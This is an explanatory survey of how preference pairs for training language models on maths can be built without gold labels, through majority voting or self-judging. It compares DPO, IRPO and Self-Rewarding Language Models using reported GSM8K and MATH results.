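# Generating preference pairs without gold labels: self-consistency voting and self-judging

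## Preference pairs and three ways to label them

A preference pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, one labeled better (chosen) and the other worse (rejected), and is used to train a language model. Developers use these pairs late in training, once the model can write fluently and follow instructions, to make the chosen responses more probable relative to the rejected ones. For essays and chat, people usually decide which response is better. Mathematics allows a simpler rule, because many problems come with a known final answer, called a gold label. A program checks each response against the gold label, and any response with the correct answer can be paired as chosen with any incorrect one as rejected.

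A model can supply its own substitute for the gold label in two ways. Voting samples several solutions to a problem and treats the most frequent final answer, called the voted label, as if it were correct. Self-judging has the model in training score its own responses without seeing a reference answer. Both kinds of pairs are called label-free because they are built without gold labels, though researchers may still use some gold labels to tune settings or pick the best version of the trained model.

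Gold labels take money, time and expert work, and for this reason *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (Prasad, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes human data as a major bottleneck. Labeling school arithmetic takes modest effort, but the effort grows with the difficulty of the problem, and problems that nobody has solved have no gold labels at all. A model can also write any number of new practice problems for itself, but these come without checked answers. Prasad and colleagues let the model write problems freely and discard those on which its own answers agree too little. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) adds that training on human preferences may limit a model to the level of the people who gave them. A stronger model could supply the labels instead, but *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that this isn't possible for a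 model already at the frontier.

### The DPO loss

The usual algorithm for training on pairs is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Earlier practice took two steps. Developers first fitted a reward model, a separate network that predicts which responses people will prefer, and then used reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high predicted reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. DPO gets by with a single loss on the pairs themselves:

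$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}
$$

The prompt is $x$, the chosen response is $y_w$ and the rejected response is $y_l$ (for "winning" and "losing"). $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, produces response $y$ to prompt $x$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model from before training. The ratio $\rho(y)$ is the factor by which training has changed the probability of a response. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss ties the model to the reference.

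The formula follows from the older two-step method. If the aim is to maximise a reward $r(x,y)$ minus $\beta$ times the divergence from the reference model, the best possible model has a known form: it multiplies the reference probability of each response by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and divides by a constant $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving this for the reward gives

$$
r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).
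$$

The Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of human choice, sets the probability that a person prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ at $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. The constant $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses, so it cancels in the difference, leaving the expression inside $\sigma$ in the loss. The label only determines which response is $y_w$ and which is $y_l$, so a researcher can replace gold labels with votes or self-scores without changing the rest of the algorithm.

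At the start of training, the model equals its reference, so both ratios are 1 and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, about 0.693. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss falls to 0.626 if training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one. It also falls to 0.626 if the chosen response becomes half as probable and the rejected one an eighth as probable, because the loss depends only on the size of the chosen response's ratio relative to the rejected one's.

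Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) observed the second outcome in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*. When they trained with plain DPO on gold-labelled mathematics pairs, the chosen responses became less probable. To counter this, they added a negative log-likelihood (NLL) term to the loss. This term shrinks only when the chosen response becomes more probable, whatever happens to the rejected one.

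Rafailov and colleagues also work out how much each pair influences the model's update. A pair gets more weight when the model currently ranks the two responses against the label. If the labels are correct, this focuses training on the pairs the model ranks wrongly. But when a label is wrong, the more strongly the model favours the better response, the harder the update pushes it towards the worse one.

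### Why the pairs come from the model's own samples

The formula allows the two responses to come from any source. Researchers call the data on-policy if the model being trained produced it, and off-policy if it came from people or other models. Lowering the probability of a mistake should help most when the model actually makes that mistake. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) compared many training methods on toy problems and full-size language models. Methods that sampled from the current model, or that explicitly lowered the probability of bad responses, generally did better than methods that only imitated good responses from a fixed dataset. The advantage was greatest when the starting model rarely gave the good responses.

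The case for on-policy pairs is strongest for tasks with a right answer. Li and Khashabi (2025), in *SIMPLEMIX*, used DPO throughout and changed only where the responses came from. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on-policy pairs beat off-policy pairs by 5.72 points on mathematics prompts and 7.02 points on coding prompts, but on-policy pairs did worse by 2.85 points on creative writing and 3.29 on personal recommendations. The scores measure how often a judge model preferred the trained model's response to one from GPT-4 Turbo, so the mathematics figure is only indirect evidence about correct answers. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026), in *CroCo*, found that off-policy responses also reduced the benefit of DPO in a multilingual setting. Drawing fresh samples continuously during training brought no improvement over preparing the pairs in advance.

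Weak starting models are an exception. In *InCo-DPO* (2025), Mistral-Base improved more when trained on pairs written by the much stronger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct than on its own. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, which had already gone through instruction training, improved more with their own samples. Using the model's own samples is also more practical for a label-free method, because they require only computing time and not a stronger model.

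A model's own samples go out of date, however, because training on the first set of pairs leaves it making somewhat different mistakes. Iterative training therefore collects new samples each round. The seed model M0 writes several responses to each problem, the chosen labelling rule turns them into pairs, and training on those pairs gives M1. M1 then writes new responses, and training on the new pairs gives M2. In the mathematics work of Pang and colleagues, the current model also becomes the new reference in the loss at each round. Plain DPO on a fixed dataset is off-policy, but the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) classifies the iterative version as on-policy.

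### Voting

Two datasets recur in this research. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) released GSM8K, which has about 8,500 grade-school word problems (7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing) that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, which has 12,500 problems from high-school competitions (7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing) in seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. Frontier models can now solve much harder problems. In October 2026, the best system in a test by First Proof (2026) solved nine of ten research-level problems, so experiments on GSM8K and MATH with small or older models compare training methods rather than measure the state of the art.

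A response to such a problem normally contains working as well as an answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that large models solve far more problems when a few worked examples in the prompt lead them to write out intermediate steps, which the paper calls a chain of thought. A model can generate this text by greedy decoding or by sampling. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token (a word or piece of a word) at every step, so it gives one fixed response to each problem. The share of problems the model gets right this way is its greedy accuracy. Sampling draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so repeated runs give different solutions and sometimes different answers.

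Self-consistency makes use of that variation. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) proposed it in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* as a way of answering questions, with no training involved. The model samples $m$ solutions with final answers $a_1, \dots, a_m$, and the method returns the answer that occurs most often:

$$
\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}(a_i = a),
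$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The share of problems on which this answer is right is the voted accuracy, or maj@k for $k$ samples. On GSM8K, Google's PaLM-540B had a greedy accuracy of 56.5% and a voted accuracy of 74.4% with 40 samples. Weighting each vote by the probability of the solution behind it gave 74.1% when the researchers adjusted that probability for the solution's length, and only 59.9% when they did not.

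The method relies on the idea that a model's mistakes on a word problem can lead to many different numbers, while all correct solutions reach the same one. Wang and colleagues proposed this as a hypothesis. In support of it, they found that accuracy on GSM8K rose with the vote share, the fraction of samples that reach the winning answer. The hypothesis holds only if errors are at least partly random. If a model misreads a question the same way each time, a large majority of its samples will agree on the wrong answer.

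Voting at test time multiplies the compute needed for every answer by the number of samples. Wang and colleagues suggested that self-consistency might also produce better training data, so that a model could afterwards give the better answer in one attempt. Prasad and colleagues apply a version of this idea to preference pairs, taking a response with the most frequent answer as chosen and a response with the least frequent answer as rejected. The room for improvement is the gap between voted accuracy and single-sample accuracy. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) treats this gap as the learning signal and finds it on three of its test datasets. But a gap alone does not make the labels good. Voting raised the older UL2-20B from 4.1% to 7.3% on GSM8K, a clear relative gain, yet more than nine in ten of its voted labels would have been wrong.

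### Judging

The other substitute relies on the idea that checking a solution may be easier than finding one. Cobbe and colleagues gave this as a reason for training separate verifiers on GSM8K. A factorisation, for example, takes a long time to find but only seconds to check by multiplying. Whether the same holds when a language model checks its own solutions is an empirical question.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) is an early systematic study of language models as judges. The judge receives a question, one or more responses and written grading instructions. It can compare two responses, score a single response, or grade with a reference solution in view. On open-ended conversation, GPT-4 agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. The study also found biases. When GPT-4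 compared two very similar answers, it gave the same verdict after their order was swapped in only 65% of cases. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 nearly always preferred an answer padded with a reworded copy of its own list. A self-judge with this last bias would build pairs that teach the model to write longer responses.

GPT-4 had more trouble judging mathematics. In 20 judgments on ten mathematics questions, it accepted a wrong answer as correct 14 times. Asking it to reason step by step first reduced this to 6, and putting a reference solution in the prompt reduced it to 3. Some of the failures were on elementary problems that GPT-4 could solve when given them separately, and Zheng and colleagues concluded that the answers it was judging had misled it. The sample is tiny and the judges date from 2023, but the result shows that a model that can solve a problem can still fail to mark it correctly.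 A self-judge also has to work without a reference solution, which is the harder condition.

Song and colleagues turned the hope into something one can measure. Let $J(f)$ be the average accuracy of responses from model $f$, and let $f[w(\hat{u}_f)]$ be the same responses after reweighting by the model's own scores, for example by dropping those with low scores. The generation-verification gap is

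$$
\text{gap}(f) = J(f[w(\hat{u}_f)]) - J(f).
$$

If the gap is positive, the model's scores contain information that training could use. On GSM8K and MATH, with 128 responses per problem, small models such as Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B had a zero or negative gap under nearly every way of asking for scores, although they solved some of the problems. Medium and large models had a positive gap when they wrote out a justification before scoring, but some medium-sized models had no positive gap when they only labeled a response correct or incorrect. These were base models, before instruction training, and each response received a single score, so an instruction-tuned model that averages several scores may do better. The dependence on model size still matters because research on label-free training often uses small models to reduce costs.

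Yuan and colleagues have the model rate each of its responses from 0 to 5, with one point each for qualities such as relevance and completeness. They average three ratings per response, then pair the highest-scoring response (chosen) with the lowest-scoring one (rejected). If the two scores are equal, they drop the prompt.

### Eight answers to one problem

Suppose a model samples eight solutions to a word problem. Five end in 12, two in 15 and one in 9. Suppose also that the model, acting as judge, gives the five solutions ending in 12 the scores 5, 4, 4, 3 and 3, the two ending in 15 the scores 4 and 1, and the one ending in 9 a score of 2. (These scores are invented for the illustration.) The pairs depend on the labelling rule, and their quality depends on what the correct answer is:

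| Source of the label | Pair if 12 is correct | Pair if 15 is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gold label | 12 over 15, or 12 over 9 | 15 over 12, or 15 over 9 |
| Voting | 12 over 9 | 12 over 9, both wrong |
| Self-judge | 12 (score 5) over 15 (score 1) | 12 over 15, the wrong way round |

If 12 is correct, all three rules give a usable pair. The gold label allows the most choice because any of the five correct solutions can be paired with any of the three incorrect ones, giving 15 possible pairs. Voting ranks a solution ending in 12 (vote share 5/8) above the single solution ending in 9 and leaves out the two ending in 15.

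If 15 is correct, only the gold label produces a pair that favors it. The voted pair trains the model to prefer one wrong answer to another, and the self-judge's pair trains it against the correct answer. The self-judge's pair would have been right if the judge had given one of the 15s a 5 and one of the 12s a 1. Voting can never overrule a mistaken majority in this way, because it always prefers the most common answer.

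A self-judge scores whole responses, whereas the gold label and the vote depend only on the last line. A good judge could therefore mark down solutions that reach the correct answer by flawed reasoning, a problem Cobbe and colleagues noted in their own labels. But a self-judge can also produce a pair when there is nothing to correct. If all eight solutions had ended in 12, neither the gold label nor the vote could have split them into better and worse. The judge would still have produced a highest and a lowest score, and the model would have trained on whatever separated those two solutions, which might be a clearer explanation or only a longer one.

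## Iterative reasoning preference optimization, the gold-label baseline

In 2024, Pang and colleagues published iterative reasoning preference optimization (IRPO), which trains a model on pairs of its own solutions, using gold labels to determine which solution is better. Their experiments used Llama-2-70B-Chat. IRPO serves as the baseline for label-free methods, and Prasad and colleagues later reran it on Llama-3 models for that comparison.

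IRPO extends *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which trained a model only on correct solutions. The researchers had the model write a solution to each training problem, fine-tuned it on the solutions that ended in the correct answer, and repeated the process with the improved model. When the model failed a problem, they gave it the correct answer as a hint, asked for a solution leading to that answer, and trained on the solution with the hint removed. With the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 3.1% to 10.7%. They also suggested that a majority vote could replace the gold label, which would allow training on questions without known answers. IRPO keeps the loop but also uses the wrong solutions, as the rejected responses in its preference pairs.

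### One iteration

On GSM8K, the current model $M_t$ writes $N = 30$ solutions to each training problem. A program separates the correct solutions from the incorrect ones and pairs them in order, the first correct with the first incorrect and so on, returning to the start of a set after reaching its end. It stops at $K = 10$ pairs per problem. If a problem has 24 correct and 6 incorrect solutions, the ten pairs use ten different correct solutions and all six incorrect ones, four of them twice. One iteration produces 55,000 to 60,000 pairs.

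The model then trains on these pairs with the following loss:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{IRPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}\right]
$$

The DPO term uses $M_t$ as its reference. The NLL term is divided by the number of tokens $|y_w|$ in the chosen solution so that long solutions don't dominate, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. After tuning, Pang and colleagues used $\alpha = 1$ and, on GSM8K, $\beta = 0.1$.

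If $m$ is the expression inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss, the DPO term pushes up the log-probability of the chosen solution with strength $\beta(1 - \sigma(m))$, which is 0.05 at the start of training, when $m = 0$. For a solution of 200 tokens, the NLL term adds $1/200 = 0.005$, a tenth as much. The DPO push weakens as the model learns to separate the chosen and rejected solutions, while the NLL push stays constant, so the NLL term is stronger once $m$ exceeds about 2.9.

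Updating the reference at every iteration lets the model move further from its starting point than a fixed reference would. Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, compared the two approaches with a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model that solves problems by writing and running Python code. After three iterations of a DPO variant, the model scored 83.9% on GSM8K with an updated reference and 79.9% with a fixed one.

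### Results on GSM8K and MATH

For MATH, Pang and colleagues switched to 20 solutions and 15 pairs per problem, put four worked examples in the prompt, and ran three iterations instead of four. The table lists greedy accuracy on the test sets, with Llama-2-70B-Chat as the starting model in every row.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None (seed model M0) | 55.6% | 12.5% |
| Imitating the dataset's written solutions | 63.5% | not reported |
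| Imitating the model's correct solutions (one round of STaR, without hints) | 65.2% | 16.8% |
| DPO without the NLL term | 61.8% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of chosen solutions, then DPO without the NLL term | 60.3% | 10.5% |
| IRPO, M1 | 73.1% | 17.7% |
| IRPO, M2 | 78.0% | 19.9% |
| IRPO, M3 | 81.1% | 20.8% |
| IRPO, M4 | 81.6% | not run |

Most of the gain on GSM8K came in the first iteration, and the fourth added only half a point. More pairs alone do not explain the later gains. When Pang and colleagues doubled the number of pairs in a single iteration, accuracy reached 74.8%, compared with 78.0% after two iterations.

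With majority voting over 32 samples, the seed model scored 70.7% on GSM8K and 18.8% on MATH. With a single greedy answer per problem, IRPO passed the GSM8K score after one iteration and the MATH score after two. Training with gold labels therefore did more than teach the model to give its original majority answer in one attempt. This baseline is probably hard to match with voted labels, because without filtering, about 30% of the seed model's voted labels would have been wrong on problems like those in GSM8K and about 80% on problems like those in MATH. Voting still helped after training, raising M4 to 88.7% on GSM8K and M3 to 29.1% on MATH.

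The comparison with STaR suggests that the rejected solutions matter. Imitating correct solutions raised the probability of incorrect ones almost as much as that of correct ones, presumably because the two are written similarly. Doubling the data for STaR brought it only to 66.9%. The advantage of pairs over imitation was much smaller on MATH, where imitation came within a point of IRPO's first iteration.

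### The dispute over the NLL term

Without the NLL term, the first iteration reached 61.8% on GSM8K instead of 73.1%. The term is meant to counter a fall in the probability of the chosen solutions. Training the model to imitate those solutions before running DPO made the fall even steeper.

*Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) offers an explanation based on the Bradley-Terry model behind DPO. A gold label implies that the correct solution is better with probability 1, which in this model requires an infinite difference in reward. Training therefore keeps pushing the probability of the rejected solution towards zero, whatever the value of $\beta$. Because correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem share many tokens, this can also damage the correct one. *Surgical Post-Training* (2026) similarly reports that late in DPO training,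 the probability of rejected responses fell drastically while that of chosen responses stopped growing.

Xiong and colleagues found that the NLL term can also hurt. They had first trained their Gemma model for three passes over 510,000 worked solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems. Three iterations of preference training then raised its GSM8K accuracy from 77.5% to 83.9% without the NLL term, but only to 81.7% with it. On MATH, the model reached 51.2% without the term and 49.5% with it. The term kept the chosen solutions more probable, as intended, but it also kept the rejected ones more probable. Xiong and colleagues suspect that it concentrated the model on too narrow a range of solutions, which leaves less to learn from in the next round of sampling.

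The main difference from IRPO seems to be how well the model already knew the task. Pang and colleagues started from a general chat model with no extra training on these problems. When Xiong and colleagues imitated this by giving Gemma only 100 steps of initial training, the NLL term helped. One iteration raised GSM8K accuracy from 50.8% to 61.0% with the term and to 57.8% without it. Both their experiments used Python, so code can't explain the reversal. The number of iterations might contribute, since the term hurt in a run of three iterations and helped in a run of one.

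The learning rate also matters. Xiong and colleagues saw reasoning collapse within a few steps of DPO at a rate of $10^{-6}$, but not at $2 \times 10^{-7}$ or $4 \times 10^{-7}$. IRPO used $7 \times 10^{-7}$ on a different model.

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, a team that included three IRPO authors, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with gold labels. They collected new responses far more often than once per pass through the data. The NLL term brought no benefit, which they attribute to the chosen responses not becoming much less probable in the first place. DPO without the term raised accuracy on a 500-problem subset of MATH from 47.4% to 58.9% when the model supplying the responses was refreshed every 100 updates. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each response relative to the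 others for the same prompt, reached 58.1%. Iterative DPO with gold labels was therefore still competitive in 2025, but it did not necessarily need IRPO's NLL term.

The NLL term is best seen as a remedy for a particular failure, which a researcher can detect by tracking the probability of chosen responses during training. The term also carries a risk for label-free methods, because a vote or a self-judge can pick a wrong solution as chosen. The NLL term then trains the model directly to produce that solution, whereas DPO alone only raises its probability relative to the rejected one.

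### Problems that give no pair

A pair needs at least one correct and one incorrect solution. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance that $N$ samples contain both kinds is

$$
1 - p^N - (1-p)^N.
$$

For a hard problem with $p = 0.02$, the chance of at least one correct solution is about 45% with 30 samples and 92% with 128. *Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning* (2025) reports that groups of 128 samples were needed to get even one correct solution to difficult mathematics problems.

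IRPO generally ignores a problem when its correct or incorrect set is empty. On GSM8K, though, Pang and colleagues added the dataset's human-written solution to the correct set, so that problems the model never solved could still give pairs. The GSM8K baseline therefore uses full written solutions as well as final answers, a further advantage over a label-free method. Zelikman and colleagues' hints were also a way to train on problems the model had failed to solve, but they contributed only 0.5% of the training problems on GSM8K and raised accuracy from 10.1% to 10.7%.

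More samples per problem also help, up to a point. Xiong and colleagues found a correct solution for 60% of problems with 6 samples, 83% with 12 and 92.5% with 30. Final accuracy on GSM8K was 82.0%, 83.5% and 83.9% respectively, so going from 12 to 30 samples added only 0.4 percentage points.

As the model improves, the shortage shifts from correct answers to wrong ones. Pang and colleagues also trained on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The number of ARC pairs fell from about 20,000 in the first iteration to 11,000 in the second and 5,000 in the third because the model no longer made mistakes on many questions. It fell even though they had raised the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, from 0.8 to 1.3 in the later iterations, hoping to get more wrong answers. Lanchantin and colleagues skipped roughly half the problems in each batch because the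 responses to them were all correct or all wrong.

Skipping a problem wastes only the computing time spent on its samples. An unfiltered vote, by contrast, still produces a pair when all 30 solutions are wrong but their answers differ.

### What a gold label does not check

The final answer can be right when the reasoning is wrong. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, give the example of simplifying 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two sixes. IRPO would count this as a chosen solution. Some of the flawed solutions they collected from a small Qwen model generalized from a few cases, and others assumed without proof that a triangle was equilateral. In what they call miracle steps, the correct expression appears after confused working, with no derivation.

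Memorization may explain part of this. When Mang and colleagues made the model answer without showing any working, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely candidates for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of the problems with other flaws. Xiong and colleagues also saw their model get an error message from its own code and still give the gold answer. They removed such solutions from the correct set before building pairs.

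Estimates of how often this happens vary widely. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), a manual check of answers to 100 MATH problems found faulty reasoning behind about 8% of correct answers overall, but 30% at the hardest level. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, used Qwen3-32B as the judge and found flaws in 20% to 40% of correct-answer solutions from three models. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, found that correct answers and valid reasoning almost always went together on MATH problems. Differences in problem difficulty and judge strictness probably explain some of the disagreement. Ding and colleagues found that many models, when asked to find flaws, object to trivial matters such as an unsimplified fraction.

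It is also unclear how much flawed solutions harm training. Ding and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards for correct final answers and found that accuracy rose, but the share of correct answers reached through flawed reasoning stayed near 30%. When they treated flawed solutions as wrong, the model improved more slowly at first but ended with higher accuracy on a 2024 high-school competition. Zelikman and colleagues likewise got worse models when they sampled at a higher temperature, which produced more correct answers from bad reasoning. But IRPO raised accuracy on the ARC questions from 77.8% to 86.7%, even though a random guess is right about a quarter of the time.

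## Self-Rewarding Language Models and their results on mathematics

Yuan and colleagues introduced iterative self-judging in 2024 and called it self-rewarding. They used Llama 2 70B, which is the same size as the model in the IRPO experiments. They wanted a better general assistant, and their prompts contained little mathematics, but they tested every model on GSM8K. Their results therefore give an early indication of how self-judging affects mathematical ability.

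### The training loop

Yuan and colleagues started with a base model, M0, and gave it ordinary supervised training to produce M1. Self-judging started from M1, so M1 is the seed model. M2 and M3 are the models after one and two rounds of self-judging.

In each round, a fixed copy of Llama 2-Chat 70B writes new prompts by imitating eight examples. The model in training writes four responses to each prompt and scores each response three times. The responses with the highest and lowest average scores form the pair for DPO, unless the scores are tied. The first round used 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942, far fewer than the 55,000 or more in one IRPO iteration on GSM8K.

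The scoring prompt asks the model to add up points, one for each criterion that a response meets:

1. The response is relevant to the question, even if it is incomplete.
2. It deals with a substantial part of the question.
3. It answers the basic elements of the question in a useful way.
4. It reads as if an AI assistant wrote it, and is direct, comprehensive and well organised.
5. It fits the question perfectly, shows expert knowledge, is engaging and contains nothing superfluous.

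The model writes a justification of up to 100 words before giving the total score. The wording of this prompt matters a lot. Before any training in judging, the model's scores agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of response pairs with this additive prompt, but on only 26.6% when Yuan and colleagues used a prompt that described five levels of quality and asked the model to pick one.

### What people and other models supplied

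The method uses human data, though no gold labels. Supervised training included 3,200 human-written examples from Open Assistant, a public dataset of conversations in which people ranked alternative responses. It also included 1,630 examples of judging. To make these, the researchers had a model trained only on the 3,200 examples score Open Assistant responses, and they kept its judgments when the order of the scores matched the human rankings. They also discarded some judgments with a score of 4, because the model gave that score so often.

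The model improved much less in a run without the judging examples. It did not always follow the scoring format, and when it did, its scores tended to converge on 4. Most prompts therefore ended in ties, leaving only 541 pairs for the first round and 429 for the second.

Yuan and colleagues used an outside model, Anthropic's Claude 2, to decide when to stop training. They saved a copy of their model every 200 steps, and Claude 2 compared each copy's responses to 253 validation prompts with those of the previous copy. Claude 2 did not label any training pairs, but its judgments influenced which version of the model they kept.

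### Results

The baseline in this table had supervised training on the instruction examples alone. M1 also had the judging examples.

| Measure | Baseline | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate | not reported | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Agreement with human rankings | 65.1% | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average response length | not reported | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| GSM8K accuracy | 50.72% | 60.27% | 59.29% | 57.70% |
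| MT-Bench, mathematics, code and reasoning (out of 10) | 3.93 | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
| MT-Bench, mathematics only (out of 10) | 3.00 | 3.05 | 3.30 | 3.50 |

AlpacaEval 2 is a set of 805 general prompts on which GPT-4 compares a model's responses with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The win rate doubled over two rounds. In a blind test on 50 prompts, the researchers also preferred the later models. The rejected responses seem to have been necessary for this improvement, since the model did no better than the baseline when Yuan and colleagues instead added 11,254 responses with a perfect score to the supervised training data.

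The model also became a slightly better judge, although it saw no new judging examples after M1. Most of the improvement over the baseline came earlier, from the human-filtered examples, which added 13.6 points of agreement. The two rounds of self-judging added 3.0. The test pairs came from Open Assistant, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the model could judge mathematics.

Responses more than doubled in length, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that this may have contributed to the win rate, since judges tend to favour longer responses. A later replication in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that length is not the whole explanation. It ran four rounds on Llama 3.1 8B with the same scoring prompt. The win rate rose from 5.96% to 19.69% while average length grew from 1,324 to 1,882. With a statistical correction for length,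 the win rate still rose from 8.73% to 19.92%. Yuan and colleagues report no corrected figure for their model, whose responses grew much more.

On GSM8K, accuracy fell in both rounds, from 60.3% to 59.3% and then 57.7%. These scores correspond to 795, 782 and 761 correct answers on the 1,319 questions of the released test set, an overall loss of 34. If the first and last scores came from independent samples, chance alone would produce a gap this large nearly one time in five, so the decline is weak evidence that self-judging harmed the model's arithmetic. The result does rule out a gain close to the one from gold labels, which raised Llama-2-70B-Chat from 55.6% to 73.1% in a single IRPO iteration. Unlike this model, though, the IRPO model was trained on GSM8K problems.

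The largest change in GSM8K accuracy happened before self-judging started, when adding the judging examples to supervised training raised accuracy by almost ten points over the baseline. Yuan and colleagues do not explain this increase. The written justifications in those examples may have given the model practice in reasoning before answering.

Results on the other mathematics tests were mixed. On MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions that GPT-4 grades, the mathematics score rose by 0.45 points out of 10 between M1 and M3. This category has only ten questions, and GPT-4's grade may reflect the quality of the explanation as well as the answer. In the combined category of mathematics, code and reasoning, M3 was only 0.24 points above the baseline. The win rate did not improve on the 52 AlpacaEval 2 prompts that cover mathematics and logical reasoning.

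Other skills declined too. Between M1 and M3, scores fell on seven of nine standard benchmarks, including science questions (from 57.51% to 53.13% on the harder ARC set) and factual questions (from 35.48% to 31.86% on Natural Questions). An explanation specific to mathematics would not account for these other declines. Yuan and colleagues compare them to the "alignment tax" that OpenAI reported in 2022, when training on human preferences made its models worse on some public benchmarks.

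### Too little mathematics in the prompts

Yuan and colleagues attribute the small gains in mathematics and reasoning to their prompts, which they derived from Open Assistant and which rarely called for reasoning. They proposed using a wider variety of prompts next. If they are right, the same self-judge should do better when the prompts are mathematics problems.

Two later studies come close to testing this, because both compared their own methods with a self-judging baseline. *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) mixed the GSM8K training problems with general prompts and science and commonsense questions. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used only mathematics problems and adopted Yuan and colleagues' scoring prompt. The table compares GSM8K accuracy before the first round of self-judging and after the last.

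| Experiment | Model | Training prompts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Llama 2 70B | general | 60.3% | 57.7% |
| Wang, Wang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | general | 53.0% | 55.0% |
| Wang, He and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | mixed, with GSM8K problems | 78.4% | 79.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | mathematics only | 88.2% | 88.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-72B | mathematics only | 92.9% | 92.8% |

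Mathematics prompts did not clearly improve results. The largest gain in the table, two points, came from general prompts. The table also shows that the method does not always lower GSM8K scores, even when the prompts contain little mathematics.

These tests are weaker than they look, however. The Qwen models had little room for improvement on GSM8K, and Zhang and colleagues used only 400, 800 and 1,200 problems in their three rounds. The scoring rule gives at most one pair per problem, so the models trained on very few pairs. The MATH dataset is harder and left more room for improvement, but accuracy there also barely changed, rising from 69.0% to 70.2% for the small model and falling from 76.4% to 76.1% for the large one.

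The CREAM experiment has a different weakness, which is that even well-informed labels helped little in its set-up. When Wang, He and colleagues replaced the self-judge with an external reward model supplemented with the correct labels, the pairs should have been much better, but GSM8K accuracy rose only to 80.8% after one round and then fell to 76.0% after two. The flat result for the self-judge is therefore weak evidence about the quality of its judgments.

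A lack of mathematics prompts may well have limited the original experiment, but adding the small numbers tried so far has not been enough.

### A rubric without a point for correctness

Correctness is not one of the five criteria. A judge might consider it under the third criterion, since a wrong answer is rarely useful, or under the fifth, since an expert would not make the mistake. But a relevant, complete and well-organised solution with one arithmetic error could easily get four points, while a correct two-line solution might get three. The resulting pair would train the model to prefer the wrong answer.

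The rubric was designed for general requests, and it worked on those, where the model's responses became longer and other judges liked them more. We would expect this if the scores mainly rewarded thoroughness and presentation. Such a rubric need not make a model worse at mathematics. If presentation is unrelated to correctness, the pairs favour right and wrong answers about equally often, and accuracy should stay roughly the same. Most of the results in the table above fit that pattern.

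### Models checking their own reasoning

Even a rubric devoted to correctness would fail if the model could not recognise its own mistakes. The best-known evidence for this concern comes from Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They had each model answer a question, then review its answer for problems and answer again using the review, for up to two rounds.

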